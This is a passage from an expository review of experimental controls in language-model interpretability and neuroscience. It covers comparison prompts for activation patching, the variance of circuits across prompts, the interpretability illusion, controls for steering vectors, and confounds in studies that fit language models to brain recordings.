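The first four rows are a crossed design, with every combination of name and position. Someone who used only "John, Mary, Mary" could not tell whether a head carries the name or its position, because both change together. "Mary, John, John" separates them. Its answer is Mary, as in the original, so copying a head that carries only the answer's name should change nothing. But copying a head that signals "the answer comes first" will make the model choose the first name in the original sentence, John. John is not the correct answer to either prompt, so the model choosing it is good evidence that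 the head carries position.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses the same reasoning for prompts that pair entities with attributes. One comparison prompt reverses the order of the pairs without changing the correct answer, and the other swaps the attributes, so the correct answer changes. The two experiments trace the separate steps of finding the right slot and reading the attribute stored there.

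Patching, like subtraction in brain imaging, misses processing that the two stimuli share. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that detect that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

The direction of copying also matters, because a researcher who copies in only one direction can miss a component that matters. Suppose an output requires two components, A and B, to carry the right signal. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, since B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the output. If either component is enough, restoring A fixes the output and corrupting A has no effect.

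### Swapped words or added noise

Instead of using a matched prompt, researchers can add random noise to the key words. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 and concluded that language models recall facts mainly in early and middle MLP layers, the parts of a network that process each token separately. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with 145 matched prompt pairs, such as one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping the words produced a much weaker one. Across settings, the peak with noise was two to five times as high.

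The methods also found different heads in the indirect-object task. When the researchers measured effects by the probability of the right name, swapping detected three of the four heads that suppress the repeated name and neither of the two that detect repetition. Adding noise detected two of the suppressing heads and one of the repetition-detecting heads.

A likely reason is that noise puts the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. On normal sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, they behaved the same way, with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that suppress the repeated name recovered the full effect after a swap but only about half of it after noise. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, relies on copied activations and cites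 the argument that copying sets a component only to values it would really take.

Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results from noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. They also found that the choice of which word to change can matter as much as the method. They missed most of the name movers when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every technique after changing the two names in the first clause.

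### Do different prompts reveal different mechanisms?

By 2026, researchers commonly treated the comparison prompt as part of their claim. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that this prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses one kind of comparison prompt that changes the correct answer's letter and another that changes the answer's content. Other researchers have measured how much the results change when the prompts change.

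Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for many pairs of prompts. The standard deviation across pairs was often about half the mean. Averaging over 100 independent pairs would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean, which is manageable. Faster approximations, which most researchers use for larger models, often had standard deviations larger than the mean. Small differences in these scores can change which connections are included in the circuit.

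Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Resampling the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.56, and paraphrasing them gave 0.80. The researchers did not paraphrase the prompts about subject-verb agreement, so the two averages cover different tasks, and the higher one does not show that wording is harmless.

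*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Templates also affected the circuits for the other two tasks in the study. Wu et al. argue that no finite set of prompts may be enough to find the complete circuit for a task.

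A network can perform one computation through several routes, so circuits that overlap little may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models that had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They kept the task the same but drew the tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common. The circuits differed in structure, yet connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

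The same tests detected a difference in six small networks that used separate components for two rules, so they are not simply insensitive, but they could still miss an advantage of one or two percentage points. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for a model of protein sequences, where four kinds of comparison input affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism it revealed. Neither study shows that the two groups of templates share a mechanism, since wording changes more than token frequency does. To test that, researchers would need to run each group's circuit on the other group's prompts.

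### A direction that works without being in use

Even perfectly matched prompts do not make every intervention trustworthy. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a case in which patching a single direction changes the output as expected although the network does not normally use that direction. Their smallest example turns an input x into three activations and then an output y:

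h = (x, 0, x), y = 2·h₂ + h₃

The network returns its input, x, through h₃. The activation h₁ also contains x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for input 5. The patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, giving (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would have given the same output. The patch has used the difference in h₁, which a probe could decode but the network ignores, to activate h₂, which the network does not otherwise use.

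Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, and searched for the direction with the largest effect on the answer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

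| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| One direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can reach the output | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, replacing either a single direction or the whole stream changed the answer. In the MLP layer, replacing a single direction had a large effect, but replacing the entire layer, which includes that direction, had no effect in the expected sense. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer cannot affect its output, so it can contain many directions like h₁.

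In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network gives the objection some support because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its three activations can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They respond that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

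The disagreement is partly about what should count as a faithful explanation, but the comparison in the table is useful either way. If changing one direction has a large effect and changing the whole component has none, the direction's effect alone is poor evidence that the component normally carries the information. The component might contain two real signals that cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that this would happen in layer after layer.

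### Controls for steering

Steering needs controls of its own, because an average effect can hide reversed effects on individual prompts and biases from the prompt format. In 2024, Tan and colleagues reported that the effect of a steering vector varied greatly between prompts, and that for some concepts, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. Some of the variation came from biases in the multiple-choice format. For example, the effect depended partly on which letter labeled the desired answer.

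In the audit of 17 models that also examined language and number neurons, Wu and colleagues computed a direction for each concept, such as "Paris", by subtracting the mean activation on neutral sentences from the mean activation on sentences about the concept. They then set stricter conditions for concept steering.

- **Control concept:** the Paris direction must raise the probability of words such as "Eiffel" relative to words for a paired concept, Tokyo, and the Tokyo direction must do the reverse.
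- **Random directions:** these must not produce the effect.
- **Comparable strength:** the size of the push must be a fixed fraction of the size of the model's own activations.
- **Held-out choice:** the researchers choose the layer and strength on some concepts and test them on others.

Comparing against a control concept achieves much of what matching the stimuli would. Sentences about Paris differ from neutral ones in being about a city, but if Tokyo is the control, a general push towards cities should promote it about as much as Paris and so largely cancel in the comparison. Comparing against random directions is a weaker safeguard, since a direction that pushes towards cities in general would easily pass that test.

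Neither control addresses the cue-word problem. Many of the sentences name Paris, and the words used to measure success include "Paris", so the direction may promote the name instead of the concept. Some sentences describe the city without naming it, which reduces this risk. Wu and colleagues say that leaving the name out and measuring the effect without a word list would strengthen the evidence.

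Without the last two requirements, steering seemed to become more effective as models grew. The researchers added directions at their original length to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the effect rose with every increase in size. But the relative strength of the intervention differed between models. The added vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activations' length, with no clear relation to model size.

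Making the strength comparable did not make the results stable. The table shows the proportion of concepts that met the conditions, first at a fixed layer and strength and then with both chosen on held-out concepts.

| Qwen3 model size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer and strength | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chosen on held-out concepts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

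Steering worked best about 80% of the way through every model, but the fixed setting used a layer two thirds of the way through. Someone who saw only the results from that setting might wrongly conclude that large models resist steering. With the setting chosen on held-out data, the effect was significant at every size, and its slope was +0.31 per doubling in size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73).

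Wu and colleagues call the original trend an artefact. Their results show that it was unreliable, but not that size has no effect, since the interval allows a moderate increase. When they kept the original strengths and the fixed layer but measured the effect against the control concept, the slope was +0.22, with an interval that barely included zero. The corrected slope is at least as large. With the controls in place, the evidence no longer justifies confidence in a trend, because five models from one family are too few to establish one.

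### Changing one concept and leaving the others alone

RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, is more demanding than a single control concept because it checks for many side effects. It covers facts about cities, people and other entities, and a method scores well only if it changes the target attribute and leaves the others unchanged. For example, an intervention that makes a model place Paris in Japan should change its answer about the country but not its answers about attributes outside the target. In the original tests on a Llama 2 model, the best method searched for directions using several attributes at once, so that training penalised unwanted changes.

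Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested steering with generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could set how strongly two labels were correlated, much as the share ρ did in the apple example. They trained several kinds of SAE on two models and, for each label, steered the feature that correlated most strongly with it.

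Before steering, most features predicted only one concept, so they looked well separated, but the interventions gave a different result. Selectivity is the size of the intended effect divided by the sum of all unintended effects on other concepts, so a score of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended change. The table gives mean selectivity at two levels of correlation between a pair of labels.

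| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between paired inputs | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The sum covers several labels, so each side effect is usually smaller than the intended one. Even so, steering was far from precise. More strongly correlated training data did not consistently lower selectivity, which suggests that this confound was not the main cause of the side effects. They may instead come from overlap between directions inside the model. The method may also have contributed. Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest normal activation and measured the results with probes, and at that strength both the model and the probes may behave unusually.

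Mueller and colleagues also steered two features together. The sum of the features' separate effects predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. In the terms of a factorial experiment, each feature had main effects on several concepts, but the two features barely interacted. A researcher who knew a feature's side effects could therefore try to cancel them by steering a second feature the opposite way. But to measure those side effects, the researcher would need sentences labelled for each concept that might change.

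## Natural stimuli and the case against tight matching

Many of the controls described so far make stimuli less like what people or networks normally encounter. People rarely read lists of nonwords outside a laboratory or see a snake beside a rope of the same shape. Some neuroscientists prefer films, stories and conversations because a brain's response to artificial material may reveal little about how it works in everyday life. Others reply that many properties of a film vary together, so an experimenter cannot tell which one caused a response.

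### The debate in neuroscience

*Nature Neuroscience* published both sides of the debate over using natural stimuli to study vision. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, noted that most ideas about sensory processing came from experiments with simple stimuli that vary in a few controlled ways. They described growing doubts about whether such experiments alone can explain how an animal sees in real surroundings. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, agreed that a theory of vision has to predict responses to natural scenes, but objected to using photographs and films of those scenes as stimuli. Movshon later repeated the point at the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, arguing that vision evolved in the natural world but that this does not mean researchers need pictures of that world to study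 it.

*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, a later study, gives an example that supports Rust and Movshon's argument. It describes a model of vision that did well on a large database of natural images but wrongly predicted basic features of visual masking, the effect in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Tests with simple artificial patterns exposed the error, and the corrected model was still competitive on the database.

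Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020) made a broader case for natural stimuli in *Keep it real*. They drew on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who accused his field of a double standard because researchers sampled participants so that they could generalise to a population, but picked stimuli by hand. He wanted them to sample situations too, keeping the frequencies and correlations found in the world. An experimenter who separates properties that normally occur together may create combinations that the brain never has to deal with.

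Nastase and colleagues add that the brain has no separate system for confounds. To recognise a face, it has to cope with changes in lighting and movement, so an experiment that holds these constant removes part of the problem the brain solves. They cite evidence that neurons in primary visual cortex are tuned differently for natural and artificial stimuli. *What naturalistic stimuli tell us about pronoun resolution in real-time processing* summarises a further concern from Hamilton and Huth (2020), that people may be less motivated to understand sentences without context.

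Nastase and colleagues still consider controlled experiments necessary for testing hypotheses, but they object to taking those hypotheses from earlier laboratory results. They also accept that natural stimuli leave properties correlated and contain few examples of rare events.

Researchers can check whether a result found with matched stimuli also holds for natural ones. In *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus*, participants heard single nouns of equal duration and loudness and judged the size of the thing named. For one participant, the researchers also had recordings from natural conversation. The findings held there too, although the speaker was different and the sounds varied much more. One participant is limited evidence, but the result shows that findings from a simple task can extend to natural speech.

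Natural stimuli can mislead as well. Researchers recording from electrodes inside the skull had found rhythmic activity that continued after abrupt changes in speech sounds, and concluded that the brain was generating the rhythm. López-Madrona, Pesnot Lerousseau and Morillon (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Stimulus*, found a similar rhythm in the speech itself, so the activity may just have followed the sound.

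### How matching can create a confound

In 1970, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave a different reason to be wary of matching. He argued that when two groups differ naturally, matching them on one property can unbalance them on another. Meehl was writing about groups of people, but the same can happen with words.

Suppose animal names are more common than tool names, with average frequencies of 4 and 3 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that children learn both at age 6 on average, and that within each category they learn a word one year earlier for every extra unit of frequency. A researcher who wants equal frequencies chooses words with a frequency of 3.5 from both categories.

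| | Average frequency | Average age of learning | Age of learning at frequency 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal names | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Tool names | 3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The categories did not differ in age of learning before the matching, but now they differ by a year. If people read early-learned words faster, the researcher may mistake the resulting difference in reading speed for an effect of category. Matching on age of learning as well would remove the age difference, but could unbalance a third property in the same way. It would also leave fewer words to choose from, as Cutler warned.

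The chosen animal names are also rarer than most ("heron") and the tool names more common ("hammer"), so the result may not hold for animals and tools in general.

Interpretability researchers can run into the same problem. To match prompts for length, Devbunova sampled users' messages that were as long as benchmark questions, although the typical message was less than half that length. Long messages may also differ from short ones in other ways, such as by including pasted documents. The problem comes from selecting items from two existing pools, so it does not arise when a researcher changes one word in a text and compares the two versions, though the edited version may be unnatural.

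### Encoding models

Supporters of natural stimuli usually deal with confounds when they analyze the data. Their main tool is the encoding model, a regression that predicts the response of each voxel or electrode from properties of the stimulus. Nastase and colleagues, for example, recommend recording responses to natural speech and testing how well a model of articulation and a model of meaning each predict them, instead of comparing lists of words and nonwords.

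The researcher first describes each moment of a story in numbers, such as the number of words per second or a language model's activations. The regression learns its weights from one part of the recording and then predicts the rest. Its score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the training average)

To control for a nuisance property, the researcher adds it to the regression. Variance partitioning, which also appears in RSA, then shows how much of a language model's fit the simple properties can explain:

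shared fraction = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of simple properties) / R² of language model

If the language model explains 4% of the variance, the simple properties 3%, and both together 4.5%, the language model adds 1.5 percentage points beyond the simple properties. The shared fraction of the variance it explains is therefore 1 − 1.5/4, or about 63%. As before, the method cannot attribute this shared part to either the language model or the simple properties.

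### Predicting brain responses with language models

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *The neural architecture of language* to compare 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. People read short passages in a scanner for the first set, listened to stories for the second, and read single sentences with electrodes on the surface of the brain for the third. GPT2-XL, the best model for the passages, explained all the variance that was not noise. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain responses better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even untrained networks did surprisingly well, suggesting that their architecture might make them brain-like.

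A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). They first criticised the original study for assigning sentences to the training and test sets at random, which meant that sentences from one passage could appear in both. Brain scans taken close together tend to be alike, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, and a regression can exploit this similarity.

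To show how much this mattered, the researchers built a model that contained no information about words, only which passage, sentence or story a moment came from and which other moments were close in time. When the data were divided randomly, it predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories, its score fell to zero, as its design guarantees. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero. Among models that take context into account, the correlation between next-word prediction and brain fit was no longer significant.

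The untrained networks' success also had a simple explanation. Sentence length and position together accounted for 98% of untrained GPT2-XL's fit in one passage experiment and 100% in the other. Feghhi and colleagues explain how a network with random weights can encode both properties. An operation in the first layer turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average, so summing the activations over all the tokens gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The network also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, which makes the activations for sentences at the same position more similar.

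Feghhi and colleagues added properties one at a time, and the table shows how much of the trained GPT2-XL's fit to the passage data these properties accounted for. A static word vector represents a word by the same numbers in every sentence.

| Properties in the regression | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
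| Also the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

"Spurious" is a reasonable word for a match based on sentence length, but less so for one based on word vectors. Word vectors represent meaning, so a brain and a model that both reflect word meaning have something in common. The results mainly undermine the stronger claim that the match comes from processing words in context. The contribution of word meaning is also uncertain in these data, because position and word count accounted for about 55% of what static word vectors predicted.

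The electrode recordings are just as hard to interpret. Word position accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's fit, but an earlier study of the recordings found that activity rises through a sentence as people build up its meaning. Position may therefore be a proxy for comprehension. All 52 sentences had eight words and many had a similar structure, so these recordings cannot separate the effect of position from that of comprehension.

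### Nastase's reply

Nastase's *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025) responded to an early version of the second paper. He called its criticism of randomly divided data "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. Most of the studies he checked had held out continuous stretches of data for testing. Researchers had also found the correlation between next-word prediction and brain fit in much larger datasets, including one with fMRI scans of 100 people and one with five hours of stories per participant. The three disputed datasets had only ten, five and five participants.

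Nastase also questioned the choice of voxels. The language localizer selects voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general, but an encoding model needs responses that differ between sentences. The localizer would select a voxel that responds equally strongly to every sentence, even though that voxel would give the encoding model no variation between sentences to predict.

Nastase co-wrote *Keep it real* and some of the studies he defends, and he describes his list as biased towards work he knows. However, the published version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper largely supports him. They reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found that only one split its data at random. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and describe the wider evidence about next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

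Longer stories do not remove every confound. Hadidi and colleagues cite a study that found a position signal in the first 100 seconds of stories and excluded those seconds from testing. A reliable fit also does not show why a model predicts brain activity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the fit did not follow the same pattern across a model's layers as the study's measures of prediction and compression, which counts against both as the main explanation. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the correlations between models and brain activity are specific to models trained on human language. Together, these results suggest a real similarity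 whose cause remains unclear.

### Sentences that share words but differ in meaning

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote sentences to separate word meaning from sentence structure. They started from six sentences, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and varied each one to make 108 in total. Some variants add or replace a detail. Others swap roles, so that the director might bring the equipment to the cameraman, which keeps the words but changes the meaning.

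Thirty people read every sentence four times in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers used RSA to compare brain responses with several models, controlling for sentence length. Across all pairs of sentences, an average of word vectors matched responses in the brain's language areas about as well as transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Most of these pairs had different words, so any model that recognised words could tell the two sentences apart.

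The results changed when the researchers looked only at the 918 pairs within the six groups. The table also shows how well each model matched similarity ratings from 502 other people.

| Model | Correlation with language areas | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of who did what to whom | 0.047 | 0.533 |
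| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The negative correlation for averaged word vectors is good evidence that the brain's responses depend on more than which words a sentence contains. The claim that transformers represent sentence meaning differently from the brain is less secure. People's own ratings had almost no correlation with the brain responses, so a model's low correlation with those responses does not show that it fails to represent meaning. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, a higher correlation than for any model in the table. Transformers can evidently distinguish the sentences, even if the similarity between their activations does not reflect the differences well. The best model in the table also relied on GPT-4 to identify each word's role.

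### Stimuli chosen because models disagree

Fodor and colleagues decided in advance which property to vary. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) instead selected sentence pairs on which language models disagreed. In each of these "controversial" pairs, one model assigns a higher probability to the first sentence and another to the second. People then judged which sentence they would be more likely to encounter.

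The study compared nine models, from simple counts of word sequences to GPT-2. On 90 random pairs of sentences from Reddit, any two models agreed 84.5% of the time on average, and the models did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted people's choices. The researchers then selected 360 controversial pairs from the same source, ten for every pair of models. In one, GPT-2 preferred "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, preferred the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who saw the pair. On the controversial pairs, GPT-2 predicted people's choices significantly better than every model except RoBERTa.

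Golan and colleagues also created new sentences by replacing words one at a time. Each replacement made a sentence less likely according to one model but kept it at least as likely as the original according to another. On these sentences, the three weakest models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. Even GPT-2, the best model, sometimes gave nonsense the higher probability, rating "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" above a sentence that all ten people found more likely.

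Like the snake and the tape measure in RSA, controversial pairs are stimuli for which two explanations predict different results. Natural stimuli may contain too few such cases. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports a similar problem in vision, where very different models appeared equally brain-like when researchers used the standard method on responses to natural videos. Controversial pairs are useful for deciding between models, but accuracy on them does not show how often a model fails on ordinary text, because the researchers chose pairs on which the models disagree. Random pairs are better for estimating that failure rate.

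### What changes for artificial networks

Some arguments for natural stimuli are weaker when the system is an artificial network. A network does not get bored by isolated sentences, and a researcher can test it on both a crossed set and a million ordinary texts in one afternoon. A researcher with access to the training data can even follow Brunswik's advice literally and sample from that data at random.

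Large samples also make statistical adjustment more practical. If two properties agree in 99% of texts, 100 texts will contain about one exception, too few to separate their effects. A million texts will contain about 10,000 exceptions, enough for a regression to use, although they may be unusual in other ways. In neural networks, unlike in brain scans, measurement noise does not hide small effects.

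Editing text is the faster way to obtain such exceptions but brings back the concern about unnatural stimuli. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes the same trade-off in brain research, where scrambling a story isolates the effect of word order but also produces something people never normally hear. If a network responds differently to a heavily edited text, the reason may be either the missing property or the strangeness of the text.

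The evidence on this risk is indirect, and the results vary with the size of the edits. Klein's synonym swaps barely changed probe scores. The nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues reduced accuracy noticeably but left it well above the baseline. Golan and colleagues' synthetic sentences caused the most serious failures, but those sentences were chosen because models disagree on them, so the results probably overstate the danger of ordinary editing. The models in that study are also much older and smaller than current ones.

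One safeguard is to discard edited texts to which the network assigns low probability. To get sentences with the same structure but different content, Hadidi and colleagues generated 170 versions of each sentence and kept the 100 with the lowest surprisal under GPT2-XL. This removes many odd sentences, but the higher probability GPT-2 gave the beheaded "rattles" shows that a network can also assign high probability to nonsense. Filtering may also create Meehl's problem if it removes more texts from one condition than from the other.

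A placebo edit like Klein's is a more direct check if it is about as large and strange as the edit under study. If scrambling the words within each clause changes a supposed "anger" score as much as removing the angry event does, the score may reflect the damage to the text.
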